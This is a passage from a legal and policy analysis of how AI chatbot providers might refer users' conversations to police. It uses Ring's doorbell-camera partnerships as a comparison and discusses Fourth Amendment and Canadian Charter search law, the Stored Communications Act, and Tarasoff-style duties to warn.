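In 2019, residents of the richest parts of Los Angeles made 3.5 posts per 1,000 people and those in the poorest made 0.5, although the poorest areas had more than three times as many reported simple assaults per head. Nationally, The Markup found a clear link between higher income and more posting in only four cities, and the reverse pattern in five.

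*The Cop in Your Neighbor's Doorbell* (Calacci, Shen and Pentland, 2022) found that a neighbourhood's racial make-up significantly affected how often people posted, and that users portrayed the people in their videos as criminal or suspicious. It also found some evidence that residents of white areas bordering non-white ones used the app to police who belonged there. An officer who relied on these posts would have got a distorted picture of where crime was happening, even if every post was sincere.

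Police could sometimes get videos without the owner's agreement. Senator Markey's office (2022) published Ring's admission that it had given police videos this way 11 times in roughly the first half of 2022, under an emergency exception. Ring decided each case from what police wrote on a form, and it declined to answer The Intercept's (2022) questions about these requests. Eleven is a small number for a company with millions of cameras, and far below the number of search warrants Ring received in 2020, which was about 1,600, up from 536 in 2019.

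Ring lost control of a video once police had downloaded it. In 2019 Amazon told Markey that Ring "does not impose requirements beyond law enforcement's own procedures" (quoted in Markey, 2022). A department could therefore keep a clip indefinitely, share it with other agencies or run face recognition on it, unless a law or its own rules forbade that.

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Ring had given every employee full access to every customer's videos before 2017 (Barr, 2023, *Ring security cameras gave every employee 'full access' to all customer video*). It also accused Ring of training algorithms on customers' videos without consent. The settlement order required Ring to pay $5.8 million for refunds, set up a privacy and security programme, and delete videos and face data it had obtained before 2018, along with anything it had built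 from them. A chatbot provider that refers users also has employees who read private material, so it has to restrict and record their access before it considers police access.

### The case for the partnerships

Owners could refuse requests for footage, and many evidently did. Friedman and colleagues looked for signs that the requests coerced people and found none. They suspected that an electronic request was less intimidating than an officer at the door. Police did find ways round the tool. One captain said his officers knocked on doors when owners didn't respond, and some agencies reportedly subsidised cameras on condition that residents hand over any footage police asked for. But police made these arrangements themselves, and Ring later barred the groups it gave cameras to from setting such conditions.

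Footage has also helped solve serious crimes. After a gunman killed two students and injured nine other people near Brown University in December 2025, police in Providence, Rhode Island, sent a Community Request. Ring says seven neighbours shared 168 videos within hours, and one of these led police to a new witness who helped them identify the suspect's vehicle. Royal Examiner, a Virginia news site, reports that doorbell footage also helped police trace the suspect's movements. There seems to be little benefit in banning requests like this one, because officers were asking about a particular crime at a known time and place, and each owner could decide whether to help.

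Public pressure also changed the product. Ring made over 100 changes during the audit, including adding a public profile for each agency listing all its requests. The Flock plan was cancelled within days of the Super Bowl advertisement. Ring cited the cost, but few observers believed that was the only reason.

### How the uses of a channel widen

Ring's history suggests how a channel opened for one purpose comes to serve others. The company first builds a permanent system, with accounts, trained officers and a form, for a purpose that few people oppose, such as catching burglars. The form makes each request easy to send. In most of 2021 police sent more than 20,000 requests and downloaded fewer than 8,000 clips, or less than one clip for every two requests. An officer who had to visit every house would probably have been choosier. Once asking takes almost no effort, people start to use the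 channel for matters that would never have justified building it.

Ring's network spared police departments the budget and the possible public debate that putting their own cameras on every street would normally involve. Nobody in a department had to feel responsible for the arrangement, either. When The Markup asked the LAPD about the alerts in its officers' inboxes, a spokesman replied, "We do not 'work with' RING."

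The company, like the police, can find new uses for the cameras and their recordings. Ring used videos it had stored for customers as training data, and it used cameras that people had bought to watch their doors to search neighbourhoods for a lost dog. Each change was a modest addition to equipment already in place.

This evidence supports only a limited claim, because police mostly used the tool as Ring had intended. Thefts from vehicles, shootings and thefts from homes made up about half of the requests in the audit. Ring also narrowed the uses between 2021 and 2024 by tightening the rules and then closing the tool. But it easily reversed these restrictions, which should worry anyone designing a reporting system. The reversal took a change of management and a new partner, and did not require a vote by legislators.

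With a chatbot, police access could start to widen with a phone call. Suppose a provider reports a user who has threatened a school, and its analyst and a detective exchange numbers. A month later, the detective calls to ask whether the company has anything on a burglary suspect. The analyst can check in five minutes and wants to stay on good terms with the police. If she checks, the provider has searched a customer's private conversations without a court order, for a purpose its policy never mentioned, and neither she nor the detective has to record the request or the search.

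### Rules for a provider's police desk

The following rules would make such a call harder to answer:

- *Fixed purposes.* The law, or failing that a published policy, should limit referrals to serious threats to life. A provider that wants to add a purpose should announce it months ahead and apply it only to conversations that take place afterwards.
- *No informal queries.* Police should send every question about a user to one address, with a case number, and attach either legal process or a written emergency request. In an emergency an officer could phone first and send the form within a day. Staff should refuse everything else, including a question about whether someone has an account.
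- *No searches by topic or place.* A Ring request went to all the owners in an area. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a request for everyone who had asked about Saturday's march, and answering it would mean searching the conversations of people whom nobody suspects.
- *A log of every contact.* It should record the officer, the type of incident, what the provider sent and whether it helped, and include the requests that the provider refused. Friedman and colleagues recommend that police keep a similar record of their searches of private cameras.
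- *Limits that follow the data.* Ring had no say over a video after police downloaded it. A provider can ask a police force to agree in advance on what it may use a referral for and when it will delete it, but only a statute can bind a force that refuses.
- *Separation from sales.* Ring's partnerships were partly marketing. If a provider also sells software to police, its salespeople should have no contact with the staff who decide on referrals.
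- *An expiry date.* The arrangement should end after two years or so unless the provider and the police publish results that justify renewing it. Most of the departments Farivar contacted couldn't have met that condition, because they didn't know how many arrests the footage had produced or had made none.

These rules have drawbacks. A detective with a good reason to ask will sometimes have to wait for a judge. A log of suspects' names is also sensitive, so the provider would have to restrict who can read it. The ban on informal queries matters most, because the other rules apply only to requests that someone has recorded.

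### Where the comparison fails

Ring's best defence is that owners could refuse police requests. An AI provider can't say the same, because someone who types a threat to a chatbot is both the customer and the suspect, and nobody asks for his consent to a referral. The closest parallel in the audit is what Friedman and colleagues call "self-surveillance", where a device people bought for their own use produces evidence against them. They urge legislators to consider limiting police searches of smart-home devices to serious offences.

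Ring owners can also turn on end-to-end encryption, which prevents Ring from seeing or sharing their videos. An ordinary chatbot service doesn't offer this option, because it has to read a message to answer it.

Public pressure will probably work less well on chatbot providers than it did on Ring. From 2021 anyone could read police requests on Neighbors, and millions of people saw Ring's Super Bowl advertisement. Chatbot providers make referrals privately, and people who discover they have been reported have good reasons not to tell a journalist.

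## When a company's scan counts as a government search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that searches customers' conversations for its own reasons. But if a provider's analyst searches a customer's conversations because a detective asked her to, a court may treat the search as the government's.

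A defendant who wants a court to exclude a conversation that a provider reported therefore has to show that he could reasonably expect privacy in it even though a company held it, and that the government was responsible for the search. Bank customers lose on the first point, which is a large part of why Congress can order banks to monitor every account. Chatbot users will probably win on it after the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a decision about phone location data. If they do, disputes over referrals will depend on whether the government was responsible for the search.

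### Records that a company holds

The modern test for a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz passing on bets. The Supreme Court held that this was a search because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Under the older approach, which looked for a trespass, it would not have been a search because the agents never entered the booth. Courts now ask whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

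In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's recordkeeping and reporting rules. De Mello Barreto picks out three reasons: officials needed legal process to see the stored records, the rules covered particular kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear use in law enforcement. Two justices in the majority warned that a much broader reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions.

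Two years later, the Court decided *United States v. Miller*. Federal agents suspected Miller of running an unlicensed distillery and had used subpoenas to get his cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in these records, because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) extended this reasoning to the telephone numbers a person dials. A robbery victim was getting threatening calls, and police had the phone company record the numbers that a suspect dialled from his home. The Court held that he too had voluntarily given the information to a company. These two rulings created the third-party doctrine.

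Neither ruling covered what people said on the phone. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had to decide whether email was more like a bank record or a phone call. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, as people do in letters and calls, which also pass through a third party. It still let prosecutors use the emails because the investigators had relied in good faith on the Stored Communications Act.

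The Warshak judges said that a customer might lose this protection if his provider announced that it would inspect and monitor his emails. A chatbot provider that tells the public it scans conversations and has staff read some of them comes closer to that description than most email companies did in 2010.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) was the Supreme Court's first major limit on the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained, without a warrant, records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's mobile had connected to over at least seven days. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. The records revealed far more about his life than a list of dialled numbers would have, and he hadn't shared them in any ordinary sense, because a phone creates them just by working.

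The Chatrie case began with a credit union robbery in Virginia in 2019. Police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users and eventually named three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that he had given up his privacy by switching on Location History, an optional Google service that only about a third of account holders used.

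Five justices rejected this argument. They wrote that people don't lose their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". They compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on a company's servers. A sixth justice, Neil Gorsuch, agreed that police had carried out a search, but relied on property law. He considered the data Chatrie's because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

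### Would a court protect chatbot conversations?

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal ruling on whether users can reasonably expect privacy in their chatbot histories. The Chatrie opinions, published in June, don't mention chatbots. De Mello Barreto lists three factors that lower courts have taken from Carpenter, which are the best available basis for predicting how courts will rule.

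One factor is how deeply revealing the information is. Location data can show that someone visited a psychiatrist, but a chatbot conversation may contain what they would have told the psychiatrist. This factor strongly favours protecting chatbot conversations.

The depth, breadth and reach of the records vary more from user to user. A person who asks for a recipe twice a month leaves few records, while someone who writes every night leaves something like a diary, which police can read from the beginning. Deleting a conversation may not remove it. *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment* (Suarez and Mieczkowski, 2026) recounts that a court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted and temporary chats, though it later scaled the order back. Light users would probably have protection too, because the Chatrie majority refused to make protection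 depend on how much data police obtained, which in that case was only two hours' worth.

The last factor, whether the company collects the information inescapably and automatically, helps chatbot users least, because they choose to type every message. De Mello Barreto thought in 2025 that this might change as AI became part of ordinary software. The Chatrie ruling has already made the factor less important, because the Court protected data from a service that users had to switch on and declined to set the percentage of people who must use a service for it to count as indispensable.

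A prosecutor could still argue that a chatbot user shares his words with the company, because the company receives and answers his messages, whereas an email provider carries them to somebody else. The Chatrie majority stressed that Google's users didn't turn on Location History in order to have a third party see or use their movements, but a chatbot user does want the provider's software to read what he types. Justice Samuel Alito argued in his dissent that if Chatrie had written a private memoir of his crimes, police could have asked the proofreader where Chatrie was during the robbery without violating his rights.

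But a person who hires a proofreader knows that someone will read the manuscript, while a chatbot user generally expects an answer from a machine. Software also processes the emails and photographs that the majority treated as private. A court that follows Chatrie will therefore probably protect chat histories against police demands. It could give less protection to users of a service that warns them prominently, before each conversation, that employees may read it. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, an account of a 2026 conference panel by the American law firm Perkins Coie, calls the question open, though the panellists thought existing rulings already required a warrant.

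The 2026 decisions on chat logs mostly applied rules other than the Fourth Amendment. In February, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with Claude weren't covered by attorney-client privilege. He pointed to Anthropic's privacy policy, which reserves a right to disclose data to government authorities, and concluded that the defendant could have "no reasonable expectation of confidentiality", according to the law firm O'Melveny. Prosecutors will quote that line in Fourth Amendment cases. But *Heppner* came before *Chatrie*, in which the majority protected Google's users even though, as Alito pointed out in his dissent, Google had also warned them it could share their data with law enforcement.

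In June, another federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records, Suarez and Mieczkowski report. That decision shows that police can get chats with a warrant, but it doesn't settle whether they need one. The same month, The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026) described a New York state ruling that blocked a private litigant from getting a user's logs because they were preparation for a lawsuit. The rule protecting such preparation would not protect someone who had typed a threat.

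Federal investigators already seem to be getting warrants. Stanford CIS (2026), Stanford Law School's internet centre, cites one the FBI obtained for a known suspect's xAI account. OpenAI's policy is to give police users' conversations only in response to a warrant or its equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and other court orders.

### When a private search becomes the government's

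These rulings limit what police can demand, but they don't prevent a provider from reading a conversation and giving it to them voluntarily. An opinion published by FindLaw traces the private search doctrine to two Supreme Court cases about parcels.

In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a carrier delivered boxes of pornographic films to the wrong business. Employees there opened the boxes, read the descriptions on the labels and called the FBI. An agent then watched the films without a warrant. The Court ruled against the FBI because the employees hadn't watched them. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express workers opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube and called federal drug agents. An agent took the bags out again and tested the powder. The Court upheld both steps because the agent learned nothing from looking into the parcel again that the workers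 couldn't have told him, and the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

Police may therefore repeat a private search but not extend it. They may not even repeat it if the private party was acting for the government, which can happen without a government order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to test workers for drugs after serious accidents and allowed them to test in some other situations. The Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both kinds of test. The Court reasoned that the government was responsible for the optional tests because it had removed the legal obstacles to them, encouraged railways to carry them out and claimed a right to the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable because they protected the public from train crashes.

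Appeals courts usually ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the police or had reasons of its own. Under this test, courts nearly always treat internet companies' searches as private. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), Yahoo had investigated users who were buying child sexual abuse from sellers in the Philippines, and had been in contact with federal agents about them. The Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo had its own business reasons for keeping such people off its service. The child-abuse statute didn't change this, because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" (quoted in de Mello Barreto).

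A clearinghouse is more likely than a company to count as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was a government entity because federal law gave it so many special powers and duties. The analyst had therefore carried out a government search, which went beyond AOL's. A clearinghouse for threats that Congress created on the same model would face the same limits, even if it were formally a private charity.

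### May police open what no employee has viewed?

According to the D.C. Circuit (2026), a Google employee sometimes confirms a match with known abuse images before Google sends a report, and at other times the software sends the report automatically. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file from an automatic report.

| Court | Case | May police open the file without a warrant? | What happened to the evidence |
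|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | Reddick (2018) | Yes | Stayed in |
| Sixth Circuit | Miller (2020), unrelated to the bank case | Yes | Stayed in |
| Eleventh Circuit | Brillhart (2026) | Yes | Stayed in |
| Ninth Circuit | Wilson (2021) | No | Court excluded it |
| Second Circuit | Maher (2024) | No | Stayed in because police acted in good faith |
| Fourth Circuit | Lowers (2026) | No | Stayed in because later events broke the link with the unlawful search |

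The courts that side with the police rely on the accuracy of hash matching. They reason that a match is almost never wrong, so an officer who opens the file learns nothing important beyond what the match already showed. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) joined them in July. *CA11*, a legal blog post on the ruling, quotes the passage in which the judges describe the disagreement.

The other courts reply that a match is only a label. DLG Learning Center's *Hash Hits, Human Eyes, and the Limits of Private Search* explains that in *Lowers*, a detective opened three files that nobody at Google had viewed. The software had assigned each file a serial number, but only the detective learned what the pictures showed. The Second Circuit (2024) took a similar view of a file in Maher's Google email account.

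The split can produce opposite rulings in state and federal courts, even on the same search. Google's report on Luke Wilson led to a state prosecution for sexually abusing a child and a federal one over the images. A California court held that police had lawfully opened the reported files and upheld his state convictions, while the Ninth Circuit found the search unlawful and threw out his federal conviction. In September 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin ruled against investigators who had opened unviewed files and refused to excuse them on grounds of good faith, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Eastern District holds that investigators violated 4th Amendment* (2025). Four months later, Wisconsin's supreme court ruled for the police in a case about a file flagged by Snapchat's software, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW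 holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

Even the courts that favour the police would have trouble approving a fully automatic referral of a chatbot conversation. Their argument depends on near-perfect accuracy, and software that looks for people planning attacks is far less accurate than that. In the earlier illustration, more than 99.9% of flagged users were harmless. If software alone flags a conversation and sends it to the police, an officer who reads it will learn a great deal that nobody knew before.

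A language model also complicates the other side's argument. A hash match doesn't show what is in a picture, but a model can summarize a conversation, including the threat, the target and the date. A court might decide that the company has then already seen what matters. It might equally decide that the summary could be wrong, and that an officer learns whether it was by reading the original. No court has ruled on this in the cases so far, and a provider can avoid the problem by having an employee read the conversation first.

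Human review protects only the parts that the reviewer read. If she opens ten messages and the provider sends a year of conversations, an officer who reads the rest has gone beyond the private search. Providers should log which messages staff opened, send only those, and say so in the referral. Proof of review matters in court. In another case, before the Second Circuit (2024), the defendant argued that nothing in the record showed that the companies had reviewed the images they reported. The court upheld the search of the images in one Facebook report and found it unnecessary to decide the argument about the others.

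### Five arrangements between providers and police

When police search without a required warrant, a judge can exclude what they found and any further evidence it led them to, but there are large exceptions. Prosecutors can usually keep evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant, a statute or a binding court ruling that later turned out to be invalid. They can also keep it if police would have found it lawfully anyway, or if later events sufficiently weakened the link between the unlawful search and the discovery. Warshak, Carpenter and Maher all established that police had violated their rights, but none of them got the evidence excluded. Alito put Chatrie's chances of getting the evidence against him excluded at "virtually zero".

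Exclusion also helps only people whom prosecutors charge. A novelist who opens his door to two officers has no trial at which to object.

| Arrangement | Do police need a warrant? | How certain is this? | What happens to the evidence if police needed a warrant and had none? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scan, voluntary referral | No, for what the provider's staff read | Very | A judge could exclude it, unless an exception applies |
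| Voluntary scan, mandatory report | No, for what the staff read | Fairly, though no court has ruled on a statute about threats | It would probably stay in, because police relied on the statute |
| Mandatory scan and report | Probably, and no judge could issue one for every user | Moderately | It would probably stay in until a court struck down the statute |
| Police suggest what to search for | Yes for a named user, probably for a topic, unclear for general advice | Very for a named user, much less for general advice | A judge would probably exclude it |
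| Police ask for more after a referral | Yes for conversations, except in an emergency | Fairly | A judge would probably exclude it, unless police would have got it lawfully anyway |

The law is most settled when both the scan and the referral are voluntary, as they were for OpenAI in June 2025. Providers have their own reasons to look for violent users, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity. Under the Rosenow ruling, regular contact with police doesn't by itself make a provider their agent. A provider would weaken its legal position if its staff took assignments from officers, or if its internal documents described the scan as a service to law enforcement.

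A law requiring providers to report threats could use either the "actual knowledge" test in the child-abuse statute or the "reason to suspect" test for banks. If Congress used the banks' test for chatbots, or fined providers for attackers they should have noticed, it would in effect be ordering them to scan. A defendant could then argue that his case was closer to Skinner than to Rosenow.

Under *Skinner*, a scan required by statute is very likely a government search, and this one would search every user without suspicion. The government would have to show that the scan served a special need beyond ordinary law enforcement, as the railway tests did. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave police the results. Supporters of the programme said it aimed to get the women into treatment, but the Supreme Court held that its immediate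 purpose was to produce evidence for the police.

A defender of mandatory scanning could cite *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000). The Court struck down roadblocks that searched for drugs, but added that police could almost certainly set up a suitable roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack, and preventing a massacre is a similar aim. But that roadblock would respond to one known danger for a few hours, whereas a permanent scan would search a billion people's conversations in case one of them was dangerous. The comparison with banks is also weak, because Shultz and Miller concerned financial records. If chats are private in the way the Chatrie majority described, the power to order banks to search accounts doesn't give Congress the power to order companies to search chats.

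Some laws fall between voluntary and mandatory scanning. A statute might require software to detect violent intentions so that the chatbot can show the user a crisis line, but let the provider decide whether to refer the user to the authorities. If the results stayed inside the company, the government would learn nothing, so a court would probably find no search. But if the provider used the same flag to report the user, the user could argue that the government had compelled the search. Legislators could reduce this risk by barring providers from using the required scan for referrals, although providers would then need a second system for referrals, and the public might wonder why a provider hadn't reported a threat that the first system detected.

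*Police suggest what to search for.* When the Treasury's financial crimes bureau suggested "MAGA" to banks as a search term, customers had little Fourth Amendment protection because of *Miller*. Chatbot users probably have more protection. If an officer asks a provider to check a named person, or everyone who discussed a particular march, the provider is searching on behalf of the police. General advice is harder to classify. A briefing on a newly common explosive may help a provider improve a scan it already runs for its own reasons, but a list of phrases with a request to report every match looks like an assignment from the police. An officer who made such a request informally could cite no statute or warrant, so a claim of good faith would be weak.

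Police can instead ask a judge for a warrant to identify a user by what he typed. The Congressional Research Service describes what may be the first example, from September 2025. A suspect in a child-exploitation case had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from Star Trek. Investigators got a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the user who had sent that prompt, which was so specific that probably only one person had sent it.

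A "reverse prompt warrant", covering everyone who had asked about pipe bombs, would be very different. Stanford CIS (2025) asks whether judges will approve such warrants and how far back OpenAI can search for a phrase. The Fifth Circuit ruled in 2024 that geofence warrants were unlawful general warrants, and the Supreme Court has left the question open. In a separate opinion in Chatrie, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson noted that police had at first wanted further data on all 19 phones and accepted data on fewer only because Google insisted. Users shouldn't have to depend on a company to negotiate for them like that.

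*Police ask for more after a referral.* A referral lets police read what it contains, but not the rest of the account. Warshak and Chatrie strongly support the view that officers need a warrant to read other conversations, and the referral can help them get one. A judge who issues the warrant must first find a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime.

This standard is awkward for referrals because the user may not have committed a crime. If he has described a massacre in detail but hasn't threatened anyone, bought a weapon illegally or taken a real step towards an attack, there may be no offence for which a judge can authorise a search. Police need some evidence that he is serious before they can get the rest of his conversations to find out.

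The emergency exception fills part of this gap. The Chatrie majority said its decision didn't cast doubt on warrantless searches when the need is compelling enough. A threat to attack a school that afternoon would qualify, but a fantasy with no date usually wouldn't. A provider's delay can also undermine a claim of emergency. When Anthropic waited from a Friday to a Tuesday to report a threat against its chief executive, police would have struggled to argue on Tuesday that they had no time to get a warrant.

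### Canada's section 8

Section 8 of the Canadian Charter protects people against unreasonable search or seizure. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement of the bill's effects on Charter rights, explains that a law authorising a search must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary. Like American courts, Canadian courts begin by asking whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, but they haven't adopted the American third-party doctrine. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada held that police needed legal authority to get the name of the customer behind an IP address from an internet provider.

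Canadian and American law differ more on what police may do after a private search. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a Winnipeg bus station smelled marijuana, had a locker opened and found a bag of it. They locked the bag up again and called the police, who took it without a warrant. Under *Jacobsen*, American officers could have looked in the locker again. The Canadian court agreed that the guards weren't acting for the police, but it held that the man who had rented the locker still had a right to privacy in it when the officers arrived, and it excluded the drugs from evidence.

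In *R. v. Cole* (2012), a school technician found nude photographs of a pupil on a teacher's work laptop, and the school board gave the laptop to police. The court held that police should have got a warrant before searching the laptop, but still allowed the evidence. Before excluding improperly obtained evidence, Canadian judges weigh how serious the violation was and how much it affected the accused against the public's interest in a trial on the facts.

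An RCMP officer who gets a referral therefore can't assume, as an American officer can, that no warrant is needed because an employee has already reviewed the material. Reading a short excerpt about an imminent attack would be easy to justify, since Canadian law also allows for emergencies. If a provider sent months of conversations about a less urgent danger, the officer would be wise to ask a judge before reading them.

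The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that the bill's penalties will push companies to give the police conversations that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. The bill doesn't appear to penalise a provider for ignoring the planned guidelines on notifying the RCMP, so the pressure may be weaker than the group suggests. The guidelines could still affect prosecutions, because Canadian courts decide whether a private party acted for the state by asking whether the search would have happened in the same way without the state's involvement. A provider that had rebuilt its scan around the regulator's guidelines would find it hard to claim that it would have.

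## Liability for staying silent and for reporting wrongly

The Fourth Amendment and the Canadian Charter limit what police may do with a user's conversation, and privacy statutes determine whether the provider may disclose it voluntarily. Tort law, under which people claim compensation for harm, determines who can sue the provider afterwards.

### What the Stored Communications Act allows

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 prohibits certain communication and storage companies from disclosing the contents of their users' messages. Four of its exceptions could cover a report to the authorities.

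| Exception | What must be true | How well it fits a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | A sender or recipient of the message agreed to the disclosure | Fairly well, if a court accepts that users agreed to it in the provider's terms |
| Emergency | The provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay | Well for an attack that seems close, poorly for a fantasy with no date |
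| Provider's rights or property | The disclosure is a necessary part of protecting them | Well for a bomb threat against the provider's office, but not for a threat against a school |
| Inadvertent discovery | The provider came across the message by accident, and it seems to concern a crime | Poorly, because the provider was looking for such messages |

The emergency exception depends on what the provider believed, so a reviewer who honestly mistakes a user's thriller for a real plan hasn't broken the Act. But the danger must seem urgent enough to require disclosure "without delay". OpenAI's current test lets reviewers refer someone who has revealed no target, means or timing, and some of those referrals may not meet that condition. For these, OpenAI would probably have to rely on consent.

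The Act allows emergency disclosures of messages only to a "governmental entity", which it defines as an American federal, state or local body. Read literally, that excludes the RCMP. A provider worried about a user in British Columbia might therefore have to tell the FBI and ask it to inform the RCMP. OpenAI's policy on government requests (OpenAI, 2026) does not distinguish between American and foreign police in an emergency.

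All this matters only if the Act covers chatbots, which didn't exist in their present form when Congress wrote it. The Act applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and to services that store or process customers' data. A chatbot provider does some of each, but the first category seems to describe companies that carry messages between other people. The protection for stored data applies only if the provider isn't authorised to access the data for purposes other than storage or processing, so a company that trains its models on conversations may not qualify.

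Even if the Act does apply, a chatbot provider may be the recipient of its users' messages. The prohibition would then hardly restrict it, because a recipient can consent to disclosure. When US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the Tumbler Ridge chats, she found that OpenAI had shown neither that the Act applies to ChatGPT nor that the company couldn't consent, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI had the burden of proof and didn't meet it, so another judge could still decide that the Act covers chatbots.

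### Privacy law in Europe and Canada

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for each disclosure. The regulation's preamble treats reporting a possible crime or a threat to public security as a legitimate interest, at least in individual cases. The company must still weigh that interest against the user's rights. Details about health, which are common in chats, get extra protection. If Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers chatbots, the referrals it requires would have a firmer legal basis, because the company would be obeying a legal duty.

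Canada's federal privacy act for businesses lets a company give the authorities information on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime someone has committed or is about to commit. The act also allows disclosure in an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security, but the company must then inform the user in writing without delay. None of the six American providers whose policies Cheon and colleagues examined promises users such a notice.

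Lee (2026), a Canadian lawyer, writes in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* that British Columbia's privacy commissioner is reportedly seeking the chat logs and OpenAI's records of its decision not to report. Lee warns users not to assume that a company will refuse to share their data.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

A person who knows that someone else is dangerous usually has no legal duty to act. The best-known exception comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill a woman named Tatiana Tarasoff. His doctors decided he needed to be confined and notified the campus police. Officers detained him briefly, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

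Tatiana Tarasoff's parents sued after Prosenjit Poddar, a psychotherapy patient, killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to a reasonably identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The duty rests on the therapist's special relationship with the patient. The court found no such relationship between Poddar and the police, who had questioned and released him.

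The therapists in *Tarasoff* called the police, as OpenAI's critics say the company should have done, but the call didn't save Tarasoff or end the case against them. California now lets therapists satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. A provider with the same duty would have to identify the person in danger and contact them as well as the police.

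The Stored Communications Act, if it covers chatbots, might bar an AI provider from warning someone a user has threatened. Its emergency exception allows disclosure to government bodies, but not to a private person such as the user's ex-wife. The Act defines a message's contents to include its meaning, so even telling her "he says he'll kill you" could violate it unless another exception applied. State tort law can't require what a federal statute forbids, so a court that wanted to impose a duty to warn on providers would have to fit that duty within the Act's exceptions or decide that the Act doesn't apply.

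California's supreme court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had said he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, and he did so within a day. The court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone because he had threatened no particular child. Other states have gone further. In 2016 Washington's supreme court extended the duty to anyone a patient might foreseeably harm. The patient in that case had killed a former girlfriend and her son without naming them as targets.

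State laws still differ on whether therapists must act on a threat. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 states that impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 that permit a therapist to disclose a threat, and four that do neither.

### The argument for extending the duty to AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, wants courts to apply a narrow version of the duty to AI companies. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

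1. Someone who has special knowledge of a serious danger, and some responsibility for the person who poses it, may owe a duty to the people at risk.
2. AI companies acquire such knowledge, because users confide in chatbots, software flags worrying conversations and staff read some of them.
3. A warning conflicts less with an AI company's other duties than with a therapist's, because the company has no comparable duty of confidentiality.
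4. A duty that begins only once software has flagged a user and a person has reviewed the case would be narrow enough to be workable.
5. Whether a company knew of a danger and did enough about it is an ordinary question of negligence, so courts could avoid disputes over whether a chatbot is a product and whether its design is defective.

Providers probably have special knowledge, at least about users whose chats their staff have read, but their responsibility for those users is more doubtful. A therapist agrees to treat a particular patient, and can change the treatment or try to have the patient confined. A provider has hundreds of millions of users and can do little about a dangerous one except close the account or tell someone.

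The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, says that *Tarasoff* already went considerably beyond ordinary tort law, because the therapist hadn't contributed to the harm. People have a long-established duty to take care when their own actions might help someone hurt others, as when they lend a car to a reckless driver. The post warns that this older rule could push companies into surveillance even without *Tarasoff*. A carmaker might have to report erratic drivers to the police, and Amazon suspicious questions to Alexa. The older rule is attractive to a victim's family because a chatbot that helped plan an attack did more than fail to warn.

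Lior's point about confidentiality shows that the law would let a provider disclose conversations more easily than a therapist could, but users might still lose as much privacy as a therapist's patients would. The woman in Florida who threatened a sheriff's office said she used AI like a diary, and a diary can contain as much private information as a therapist's notes.

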